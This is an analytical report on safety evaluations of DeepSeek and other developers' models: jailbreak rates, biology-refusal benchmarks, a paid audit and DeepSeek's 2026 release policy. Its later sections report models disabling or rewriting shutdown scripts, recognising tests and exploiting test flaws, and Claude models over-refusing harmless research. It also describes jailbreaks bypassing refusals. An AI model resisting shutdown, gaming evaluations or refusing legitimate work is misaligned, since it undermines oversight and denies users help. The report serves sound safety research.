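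To compare the models' safety, CAISI sent them overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

This gap is far wider than the one Cisco found between R1 and GPT-4o or Llama. Much of the difference is probably because CAISI instead compared DeepSeek's models with ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had released between May and August 2025. The prompts and the jailbreak also differed, so the two results can't be compared directly. Still, the two tests together suggest that the leading American developers made their models much harder to jailbreak during 2025, while DeepSeek did not.

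The description of the technique as "common" also counts against DeepSeek. Its promised red-teaming should have caught a technique already in wide use, whereas any model may be vulnerable to a new attack that its developer could not have foreseen.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service. The test therefore left out DeepSeek's own filters, and the result may overstate how easily its app can be jailbroken. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. If CAISI included it in the jailbreak comparison, publishing the weights does not by itself explain DeepSeek's result.

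The evaluation had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to assess Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" in which "American AI dominates". The measurements are more reliable than his description of them. DeepSeek's weights are public, so other researchers can test the same models, and a gap between 94% and 8% is too large for a slightly unfair choice of prompts to explain.

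NIST also said that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In June, Clark had told Congress that Anthropic saw DeepSeek intervening in its models' behaviour mainly over political conformity. Both claims come from interested parties, but they are consistent with the Chinese regulator's focus on political content.

### DeepSeek's own account

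That same month, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained the model to be safe and how safe it judged the result to be.

For the training, DeepSeek's researchers collected 106,000 prompts with model-written replies and labelled each reply safe or unsafe under the company's guidelines. They used these examples to train a second model, which scored R1's replies, including the written-out reasoning, during R1's training. DeepSeek had thus made a real effort before any of the outside tests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, which stated months earlier that R1 had not undergone extensive safety training, seems to have underestimated that effort.

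The final round of R1's training lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the safety and helpfulness graders only in the last 400, because its researchers had found that with more steps a model may learn to exploit a grader's flaws instead of improving. This limit was technically sound, but it left less training to counteract any loss of caution from the earlier rounds.

DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 alone as "moderate" and comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It rated the model's safety higher with the company's risk control system, a serving-layer guardrail, but that rating does not apply to downloaded copies of R1, which don't include the system. Cisco's result supports the comparison with GPT-4o, but that is a low standard, since the program had jailbroken GPT-4o on 43 of 50 prompts.

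The paper is the closest DeepSeek came in 2025 to answering for the faults that others had found. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* reported that accounts on the Chinese platform WeChat had published full translations of the Amodei interview, so DeepSeek's staff could easily have heard of these faults. Three months after that interview, DeepSeek released R1-0528, which refused only four of Anthropic's 24 questions. Anthropic never published a count for the original R1 on the same questions, so the update may have been a small improvement, but it clearly did not fix the problem. Still, DeepSeek published a mediocre safety rating for its best-known product in a scientific journal, which a company indifferent to safety would be unlikely to do.

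### Jailbreaks, conviction and biology

OpenAI's written policy prohibited weapons help, yet Cisco's program jailbroke GPT-4o nearly as often as R1. A high jailbreak rate therefore cannot show that a developer rejects the norm. It reflects how much work the developer has put into making refusals hold, which depends on money, skill and priorities as well as belief. In early 2025, Meta's largest model and one of OpenAI's had high jailbreak rates like R1's, so the results did not divide neatly between Chinese and Western developers. By the autumn, the divide looked much more national in CAISI's comparison, although that covered only one Chinese developer and two American ones.

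Plain requests are a better guide to whether DeepSeek practised the norm, and the results are less dramatic but still unfavourable. R1 refused many direct requests, so DeepSeek had evidently trained it to refuse some things. But R1 also gave more harmful answers than V3 had, and its successor answered most of the weaponization questions that Anthropic's experts found concerning. A company that treated weapons help as unthinkable would probably have tested for it specifically and delayed the model's release until it refused.

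Very little of this evidence concerns biology, only 24 questions that Anthropic has not published and a handful of prompts in Cisco's sample that included chemistry and drugs. NIST's announcement gave no separate figure for biological requests. DeepSeek was not the only developer to leave the subject unexamined. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) looked in July for trials like Anthropic's, in which people planned a biological attack with and without a model's help. None of the six other developers it checked, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had reported one.

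Weak refusals were tolerable only while the models lacked the knowledge to be dangerous, and that was already becoming harder to assume. In May 2025 Steven Adler, who had led work on dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, argued in Lawfare that testers had judged earlier leading models not capable enough to cause extreme harm, but that the world could no longer count on this. He asked what would happen when a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" was widely available. Clark put the R1 models about six months behind the American frontier when they came out. On that estimate, DeepSeek could have matched the Claude 4 models of May 2025 by around the end of the year, and any failure of its refusals would then have been much more dangerous.

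## Refusal rates of ten developers compared in 2026

The 2025 tests of DeepSeek contained few questions about biology, and none compared more than a handful of developers. In July 2026, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published a much broader comparison, *BioTIER*. They sent 542 biology prompts to 52 models from ten developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. The results are mainly evidence of whether developers follow the weapons-refusal norm when a user simply asks for help.

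### Prompts and grading

Fifteen specialists with doctorates in virology, microbiology and related fields wrote the prompts by hand, and reviewers had to agree on each one. The prompts fall into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers the narrow range of topics that SecureBio considers most dangerous. It recommends that models refuse these for all general users.
- Biomedical dual-use research of concern (149 prompts) covers knowledge that attackers could misuse but that some scientists need. SecureBio recommends that models refuse the public and answer verified researchers.
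- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless questions, including some that border on dangerous subjects, such as the diplomatic history of biological weapons. Models should always answer these.

The main score is the share of the 398 catastrophe and dual-use prompts that a model refuses. It covers more than the norm of refusing weapons help, because a developer could rule out such help and still want its model to answer a virologist's dual-use question. A model that refused every catastrophe prompt and answered every dual-use prompt would score 63%, so willingness to answer scientists' dual-use questions cannot explain a score far below that.

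The researchers sent each prompt to each model ten times, as a single message with no tools and no jailbreak. They recorded a refusal whenever the developer's filter stopped the exchange. If the model replied, three smaller models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether the reply contained the specific content the prompt asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, while a vague or evasive reply counted as a refusal. The three graders agreed about 96% of the time.

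If a reply was empty, the graders read the model's written-out reasoning. If there was no reasoning either, the researchers recorded a refusal, so they may have counted an occasional technical failure as a refusal. Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark's development, although the researchers say that funders had no part in the prompts or the analysis.

### Scores from 6% to 96%

The table lists at least one model from each developer. The researchers tested most models once, between April and June 2026, and retested four of them on 2 July.

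| Model | Developer | Weights | Share of the 398 prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | closed | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | closed | 94.9% in May, 95.0% in July |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | closed | 80.2% in May, 68.0% in July |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | closed | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | closed | 67.2% in May, 52.3% in July |
| gpt-oss 120B | OpenAI | open | 47.1% |
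| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | closed | 45.5% in May, 73.5% in July |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Alibaba | open | between 30% and 50% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | open | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | open | under 30% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | open | under 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | open | under 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | open | between 9% and 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | open | 5.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 refused so few prompts that it must have answered about nine in ten of the catastrophe prompts, even if all its refusals were in that set. Mistral's three models all scored between 9.1% and 10.2%. Other figures in the paper allow closer estimates for the models listed as under 30%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each consistently refused (in at least seven of the ten runs) about 19% of the prompts, and Llama 3.3 refused about 11%.

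American developers also scored this low until recently. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9 to 12% of the prompts, roughly the same as Mistral's, while the Gemini 3 generation refused about 45 to 54% when first tested. OpenAI's GPT-4 series refused 11 to 26%, and its GPT-5 series refused 47 to 73%. A low score in 2026 may therefore mean that a developer's safety work is a generation behind, rather than that it has rejected the norm. DeepSeek's refusal rate also seems to be rising, as V3.1 consistently refused 19 of the 398 prompts and V4 Pro about 76.

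Anthropic's scores also vary by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%, less than GLM 5.2. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's practice of putting its strictest protections on its most capable models. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but a taboo in Tannenwald's sense would not depend on how capable the model was. The company with the strictest refusals instead adjusts them to its estimate of the danger.

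When four of the models were retested after about seven weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen by 28 percentage points, GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's had fallen by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's had not changed. In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter on Google's servers, but by July nearly all of them did. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes these shifts as evidence that companies keep modifying their safeguards after release, and SecureBio now runs a public tracker for this reason. A single score is therefore a poor guide to how a hosted model will behave a few months later. The changes also went in both directions, which suggests that refusing weapons help is not a settled matter inside these companies.

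All 52 models refused ten of the 398 prompts in at least seven of ten runs, and nine of those ten were in the catastrophe set. Every model refused four prompts in every run. The ten prompts mostly concern topics such as evading legal controls or choosing targets, where a hostile purpose is presumably easier to recognise than in a technical question about a virus. Even DeepSeek-V3.1 had evidently learned to refuse some prompts, so all ten developers' models refuse a common set, but it makes up only 2.5% of what SecureBio thinks they should refuse.

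Most of the models also answered all twelve prompts on one catastrophe theme, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered half. Nearly every developer has this gap, including Anthropic, which clearly did not want to be permissive, so their safety teams probably overlooked the danger.

### Separating country from openness

American companies hold the top of the table and Chinese companies much of the lower half. Country may not explain this difference, because SecureBio classes every Chinese model it tested as open-weight, while most of the American models are closed. Open-weight models may refuse less wherever they are developed, for instance because no filter comes with the weights.

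Two comparisons help separate the effect of open weights from the effect of country. The American company OpenAI released GPT-5 and gpt-oss 120B in the same week of August 2025, but only gpt-oss is open-weight. GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the prompts and gpt-oss 47.1%, a gap of about 26 points. GLM 5.2 is also open-weight but comes from China, and it refused 33.4%, about 14 points less than gpt-oss. By this rough comparison, openness matters about twice as much as country.

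Other differences within each pair weaken that conclusion. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship, while gpt-oss was a less capable model. OpenAI also sells a smaller closed model, GPT-5 mini, which refused 46.9%, almost the same as gpt-oss 120B. The 26-point gap might therefore come entirely from the extra safety work that a company puts into its flagship, rather than from openness. Size alone does not fully explain the differences, though, because the even smaller GPT-5 nano refused 59.6%.

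The 14-point gap between gpt-oss 120B and GLM 5.2 is just as hard to attribute to country, because the two models also differ in developer, size and age, and GLM 5.2 is much newer. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss refused 37.1%, so two sizes of one American model differ by ten points. Meta's Llama 3.3, an older American open-weight model, refused less than GLM 5.2 did. GLM 5.2 refused 28 points more than DeepSeek-V3.1, so the gap between these two Chinese developers' models is twice the gap between GLM 5.2 and gpt-oss 120B.

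The evidence fits a difference between companies better than a difference between countries. A firmer answer would require testing a closed Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5 on the same day. Among the open-weight models, none refused even half of the prompts, and the one that refused most often was American.

### What RefusalBench found about country

Two months earlier, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) had tested the effect of country directly. The team works at Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company where researchers had noticed that one provider's model would answer a routine request that another's refused. The benchmark has 141 protein-design prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group set the same task and differ only in the target: a harmless human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), or one from a toxin or an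 organism under the strictest controls (dual-use).

The researchers ran each prompt five times on 19 models, and three other models graded the replies. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. To test for an effect of country, the researchers ranked ten American and six Chinese models by how often they refused the benign prompts, and checked whether the American models tended to rank higher. If country made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.393).

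This evidence is much weaker than the phrase "jurisdiction does not predict refusal" suggests. With six models in one group and ten in the other, the test could easily miss a moderate difference, as Weidener and colleagues acknowledge. Mistral was the only European developer, so a European comparison was impossible. Most importantly, the researchers ran the test only on harmless prompts, to rule out differences in how models judge risk. The result therefore concerns whether American models refuse legitimate science more often than Chinese ones, and provides almost no evidence about weapons.

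A separate set of 15 prompts tests the norm more directly. Each is a request for practical help with an openly harmful aim, with no defensive or medical reason given. The researchers expected any well-behaved model to refuse these at least 95% of the time. The table compares refusal rates for these prompts with those for the dual-use and benign ones.

| Model | Openly harmful prompts | Dual-use prompts | Benign prompts | Youden's J |
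|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.298 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.132 |
| GLM-5 | 73.3% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 0.085 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 72.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 0.081 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 48.0% | 8.9% | 2.6% | 0.064 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | −0.004 |
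| GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.7% | 42.1% | 4.3% | 0.379 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.013 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

On the openly harmful prompts, the median American model in the full panel refused 98% of the time and the median Chinese model 60%. Four of the twelve American models are versions of Claude, and without them the American median falls to 67%, close to the Chinese figure. Both countries have models near the top and near the bottom. Small American models such as GPT-5.4 Mini and Amazon's Nova Pro refused about a tenth of the time. These figures are rough because there were only 15 prompts, but they are some of the best evidence available on undisguised requests. They suggest that much of the apparent gap between the two countries exists because Anthropic's models refuse more often than other developers' models.

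The study's analysis of providers supports this. After adjusting for the type of task and level of risk, the researchers found that the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic models as for other models. The plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 78, because the panel contains so few models. They found no comparable pattern among the other companies, so the link between provider and refusal is specific to Anthropic. Nearly all of Claude's refusals cited the same safety policy in much the same form, which suggests that they came from a filter on Anthropic's servers rather than from the model itself.

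### Youden's J and the case of Kimi

A model could score 100% on any set of dangerous prompts by refusing everything. Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic medicine, corrects for this by subtracting the share of harmless prompts a model refuses from the share of dangerous prompts it refuses. J is 1 if a model refuses every dangerous prompt and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of dangerous prompts and 3.0% of harmless ones, giving it the highest J in the panel, 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of dangerous prompts but also 91.5% of harmless ones, for a J of 0.038.

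J depends on which prompts are counted as dangerous. The main version treats refusing the dual-use prompts as correct, but many of them are plausible research requests. For example, designing a protein that binds a toxin could be a step towards an antidote. A developer that chooses to help with such research therefore gets a low J. If we use the 15 openly harmful prompts instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from 0.132 to 0.922 and Z.ai's GLM-5 from 0.085 to 0.729. This second version is closer to the weapons-refusal norm. GLM-5 scores higher on it than any version of Claude, which loses points for refusing harmless work. DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 stay near zero on both versions.

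Kimi K2.6's RefusalBench result is the hardest to reconcile with BioTIER. The model refused 95% of the prompts in RefusalBench, including nearly all the harmless ones, but in BioTIER it refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts and answered about 98% or more of the harmless ones. Neither paper explains the difference. RefusalBench consists entirely of protein design prompts, but that may not be the reason, because BioTIER's harmless set includes six prompts on protein engineering, and Kimi could not have refused most of them and still scored so high.

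The instructions that accompany a prompt can also change the result. Weidener and colleagues tested several versions of these instructions on five models, not including Kimi. Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing nothing to refusing 87% of prompts when they told it to decline anything risky, and Mistral Large 3 went from zero to 36%. A business can therefore make even a model that refuses almost nothing by default refuse more. In the main test, the researchers instructed every model to answer "as completely as possible", which should have made refusals rarer.

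A filter seems more likely. Anyone can host an open-weight model, and the researchers reached many of their models through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other companies' servers. If one host ran a crude filter that blocked protein design, Kimi would appear to refuse almost all protein design requests and very few others. This is a guess, but it fits how little Kimi's refusals varied with the danger of the request. Until someone tests the weights directly, Kimi's 100% refusal rate on openly harmful prompts is weak evidence that Moonshot trained the model to refuse them.

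The two benchmarks agree better for most other developers. In both, Claude refuses dangerous requests most often, Grok and OpenAI's larger models refuse noticeably less often, and Mistral's and DeepSeek's models refuse very little. Z.ai's and Alibaba's models fall in between, and they refuse openly harmful requests much more often than technical ones. Google's model had the same weakness in May, when it refused 96% of RefusalBench's harmful prompts but less than half of BioTIER's.

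### The cost of refusing too much

Developers that loosen their safeguards often cite over-refusal, as Anthropic did when it cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026. Weidener and colleagues note that companies now compete to reduce it, claiming fewer false refusals with each new generation of models. Over-refusal harms scientists' work because when a model is one step in an automated research process, a refusal can stop the whole process, even if the project is harmless.

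How often models refuse harmless prompts depends on the test. In BioTIER, most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Five others, among them Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's o3, answered between 95 and 98%. Only versions of Claude fell below 90%, and the lowest were Opus 4.7 at 78.7% and Sonnet 4.6 at 76.3%. Most of their mistaken refusals concerned questions close to dangerous subjects. But BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual, and RefusalBench found higher refusal rates on practical tasks. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of its benign prompts. Anthropic's models refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure, but 84% of those to design an enzyme.

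Claude Opus 4.7 also shows that a stricter model is not always safer. It refused 76.6% of the benign prompts, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6, although both versions refused every dual-use prompt. The change made the model much less useful to researchers, with no safety gain that the benchmark could detect, though it may have made the model harder to jailbreak, which the study did not test. A later entry in Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, the study's online table, puts Opus 4.8 at 57%. In the same table, MiniMax M3 refuses 29% of dual-use prompts, about twice its predecessor's rate, but it also refuses 21% of benign ones, up from 6%. Two of the three graders had changed by the time of these later entries, so small differences from earlier results mean little.

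Research agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, face a similar problem. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* (Wintermute et al., 2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and many combinations refused legitimate work at least as often as hidden threats. Most refusals came from filters that acted before the agent began to reason. Agents with room to reason occasionally recognised threats that they otherwise missed, but the filters left few cases to judge from.

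Over-refusal is therefore a fair objection to safeguards as strict as Claude's, but it doesn't justify having almost none. When Google added its filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro, refusals of dangerous prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two points. Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful prompt in RefusalBench and only 3% of the benign ones. LatchBio later reported that a newer version, Grok 4.6, detected malicious intent in biological work with no mistaken refusals, and that it did so through the model's own behaviour, while others relied on separate filters. A company whose model refuses 6% or 10% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts could make it refuse many more with little effect on legitimate users.

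### What a refusal rate says about danger

These tests record whether a model answers, but an attacker would also need the answer to be right. BioTIER's graders checked whether a reply contained the requested information, but not whether it was accurate. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit on the information a user could obtain, not as a measure of real help. DeepSeek-V3.1 may have answered nearly everything and got much of it wrong. Anthropic similarly found in 2025 that the R1 models were more willing to help than able to.

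A model can also refuse and help in the same reply. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters off. On one task the model partly or fully refused 23% of the time, yet it usually submitted a partly correct answer. In other cases it declined and then offered a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the original aims. BioTIER's graders should catch some of this, because they look for substantive help. The program that graded replies to RefusalBench's openly harmful prompts would probably miss such help, because it searched only the first 600 characters of a reply for refusal phrases.

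Hedged answers also make refusals harder to count. On RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial help 64% of the time and DeepSeek R1 36%, usually leaving something out or adding a caveat. Nine of the 18 leading models regularly gave partial help and refused fewer than half of the prompts. Nobody has yet established how useful those replies would be to an attacker.

A model with a high refusal rate can still be useful in smaller ways. The pre-release GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on SecureBio's test of practical virology and refused none of the questions. That test leaves out openly hazardous material and asks about laboratory methods with both good and bad uses. SecureBio thought the model's caution would probably limit what a novice could gain, but still worried that a skilled person could use it to plan. Neither benchmark covers jailbreaks or long conversations,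 so their scores also don't show how well a model would resist someone who kept trying.

There is less evidence from real laboratories. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related tasks with or without models from mid-2025. The models made no statistically significant difference overall, although there were hints that they helped with some steps. So many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed an effect. Earlier, the research group Epoch AI reviewed AI companies' published evaluations and found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It attributed this largely to how little the evaluations could reveal, and concluded that Anthropic had still been largely justified in tightening its safeguards.

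## DeepSeek in 2026: an outside audit and a risk policy

In April 2026, DeepSeek released a new flagship model, V4 Pro, again with open weights. By then, outsiders had been publishing evidence of weak refusals in its R1 models for more than a year, so V4 Pro gives some idea of what the company had done about the problem.

In May, FAR.AI, an American research group, published a test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Its researchers sent the model dangerous requests about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism through DeepSeek's own API, the interface developers use to build on a hosted model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that V4 Pro refused every direct request, but that adversarial inputs bypassed nearly all of these refusals. DeepSeek had apparently not fixed a weakness already known from an earlier model.

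### Blatant requests and technical ones

The perfect score on direct requests seems to contradict V4 Pro's result on BioTIER, SecureBio's set of 398 biology prompts, of which it consistently refused only about 76. SecureBio considers 249 of the prompts most dangerous, and even if all 76 refusals were among those, V4 Pro consistently refused less than a third of them.

The most likely explanation is that V4 Pro is much better at recognising hostile wording than hazardous content. FAR.AI's direct requests were openly harmful, whereas many of BioTIER's prompts, which biologists wrote, presumably read like technical questions with no stated aim. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same weakness that spring.

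Differences in how the two groups ran their tests may also have contributed. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own service, whose filters may have blocked some requests that the model would have answered, although the researchers credit the model's built-in safeguards. They also do not say how many prompts they used, and a perfect score means less if the list was short.

Either way, DeepSeek had clearly trained V4 Pro to refuse some requests, which was much less evident with R1. But someone with enough expertise to ask a precise technical question is probably more dangerous than someone who announces a plan to build a weapon, and V4 Pro would often have answered the technical question.

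### Concordia AI's assessment

DeepSeek updated V4 Pro in August and paid Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that co-wrote the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, to assess the new version. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared on 25 November. The assessors say they designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results themselves. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the outcome. Concordia told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had also given up any right to review, change or block the findings. Stan (2026) summarises the newspaper's report in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

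These are good terms for a paid audit, though they don't remove every conflict of interest, since a consultancy usually hopes for more work from its clients. An unpaid test found similar results where the two overlap. In October, another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, tested a related model, V4.1 Flash, with no money or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of trials after a warning that shutdown was imminent. Concordia found that V4 Pro, without guardrails, rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases. The models differed, and the tests may have too, but Concordia does not seem to have gone easy on its client. Fangcun's tests did not cover biology, so that part of Concordia's assessment has no similar check.

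Concordia AI tested the model as a black box, judging its outputs without examining its inner workings. It ran tests with and without guardrails, and compared the model with four others: the April version of V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The tests covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and how well the safeguards withstood deliberate attack.

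In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. The assessors were still concerned about misuse, most of all in biology and cyberattacks. V4 Pro exceeded human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and they thought it might reduce the knowledge needed for certain dual-use tasks, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. It knew a lot about chemistry, but other models did better on difficult reasoning and on knowledge of hazardous compounds.

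The assessors found V4 Pro substantially safer than its April predecessor. Under attacks that adapted to its responses, however, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. (Subtracting one range from the other would not show how much protection remained, because the largest loss and the largest gain may have been in different areas.)

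The gain in biology may mean that DeepSeek put particular effort into filtering biological requests on its own service, which would suggest that it takes the weapons-refusal norm seriously there. Or biological requests may be easier for a filter to spot than, say, attempts at manipulation. Either way, downloading the weights removes the most protection in biology. With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the assessment, but without them it broke safety rules much more often.

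Concordia AI therefore warns against treating a low level of dangerous capability as proof of low risk, especially for open-weight models. It also doubts some of its own measurements. On some well-known benchmarks, including the one for resistance to shutdown, the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. The model also tended to look for the answers or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problem, which could make it seem more capable than it is. A model can also seem less capable than it is if it refuses questions meant to measure its knowledge. The assessors checked their logs for all three problems, but found few actual shortcuts.

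### The policy of 3 December

Eight days after the assessment, DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, meaning the risk of harm on a very large scale. The fullest account is 程's report for the Chinese technology site Zhidx, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For chemical and biological risks, DeepSeek asks whether a model would make it easier to design, develop, acquire, release, spread or use a weapon, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). None of the four areas covers radiological or nuclear weapons, the other two categories of CBRN.

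Before a release, DeepSeek asks what the model can do in each area, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that form of release would reduce the risk to an acceptable level (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). The company assesses its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately.

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek does this separately for each risk area, so a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still be in the top tier for biology.

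| Tier | Where the model stands in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
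| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

The red lines come from version 2.0 of the framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory publish. In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek considers where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do, according to 观察者网. It then judges how close the remaining risk comes to a red line. Concordia, which audited V4 Pro, also helped write the standard by which DeepSeek will judge later models. The framework gives DeepSeek's policy a published basis, but Concordia is a less independent judge of the standard's quality because it helped write it.

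DeepSeek also promises to test, without the usual filters, any model whose weights it plans to publish. The company's reason is that those filters do not come with the weights, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai. The testing rule is probably the most useful in the policy, because DeepSeek's better safety rating for R1 had depended on such filters.

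DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It may instead pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

An AI science and technology ethics committee oversees all this. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It approves the release of weights at L2 and L3 and receives reports of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that release them. But all the committee's members work for DeepSeek, and outside experts take part only when the committee invites them.

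### What the policy leaves to DeepSeek

The policy contains no numerical limits. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and does not commit to publishing its full analyses of the safety margin. Each model's published documentation will include a statement that DeepSeek has evaluated the model, a summary of the results, and the reasons for releasing it. Outsiders will learn what DeepSeek concluded but may not be able to check how large a "sufficient" margin was.

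The tiers also judge a release relative to what other developers have already published. Concordia found that the August version of V4 Pro was weaker than the best open-weight models in every area. If DeepSeek's own comparison came out the same way, the model would be L1 throughout and would need no red-line analysis or committee approval, even though it outperformed people on some biology benchmarks and its safeguards weakened badly under attack. Whether this is a sensible way to judge a release is part of a wider dispute about open weights.

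The published accounts describe no rule that a model must refuse to help with weapons, but parts of the policy bear on refusals indirectly. DeepSeek's second question, about what a model is inclined to do, should reveal whether the model readily answers weapons questions. 程 reports that the company also promises to build safety into its models through data filtering and later training, and that at L2 it prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. Trained refusals are one of the few safeguards that could do so, although users who alter the weights may remove them.

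Those provisions still allow DeepSeek to release a model that answers some weapons questions if it judges the risk acceptable. OpenAI's rule, by contrast, bars steps towards a CBRN weapon however little they would add to the danger. DeepSeek's policy is about managing risk and doesn't declare that helping with weapons is wrong in itself. That doesn't necessarily make it less safe, because a company that declines to publish a highly capable model may prevent more harm than one that publishes it with refusals that users can remove.

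The policy also says that DeepSeek's licences and terms of use will cover the harms it lists. But the company releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how people use them. Any ban on weapons work would have to be in separate terms, and DeepSeek would have little chance of enforcing it against someone running the model on their own computer.

The policy may not be in force as written. On 4 December, a day after the policy appeared, 观察者网 reported that DeepSeek had removed it from its website, though users had saved copies. The outlet gave no reason. DeepSeek may have been correcting the text or reacting to the many developers who feared that the company was about to abandon open source. If DeepSeek republishes the policy with the conditions for L2 and L3 intact, the removal will matter little.

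### DeepSeek on the four tests

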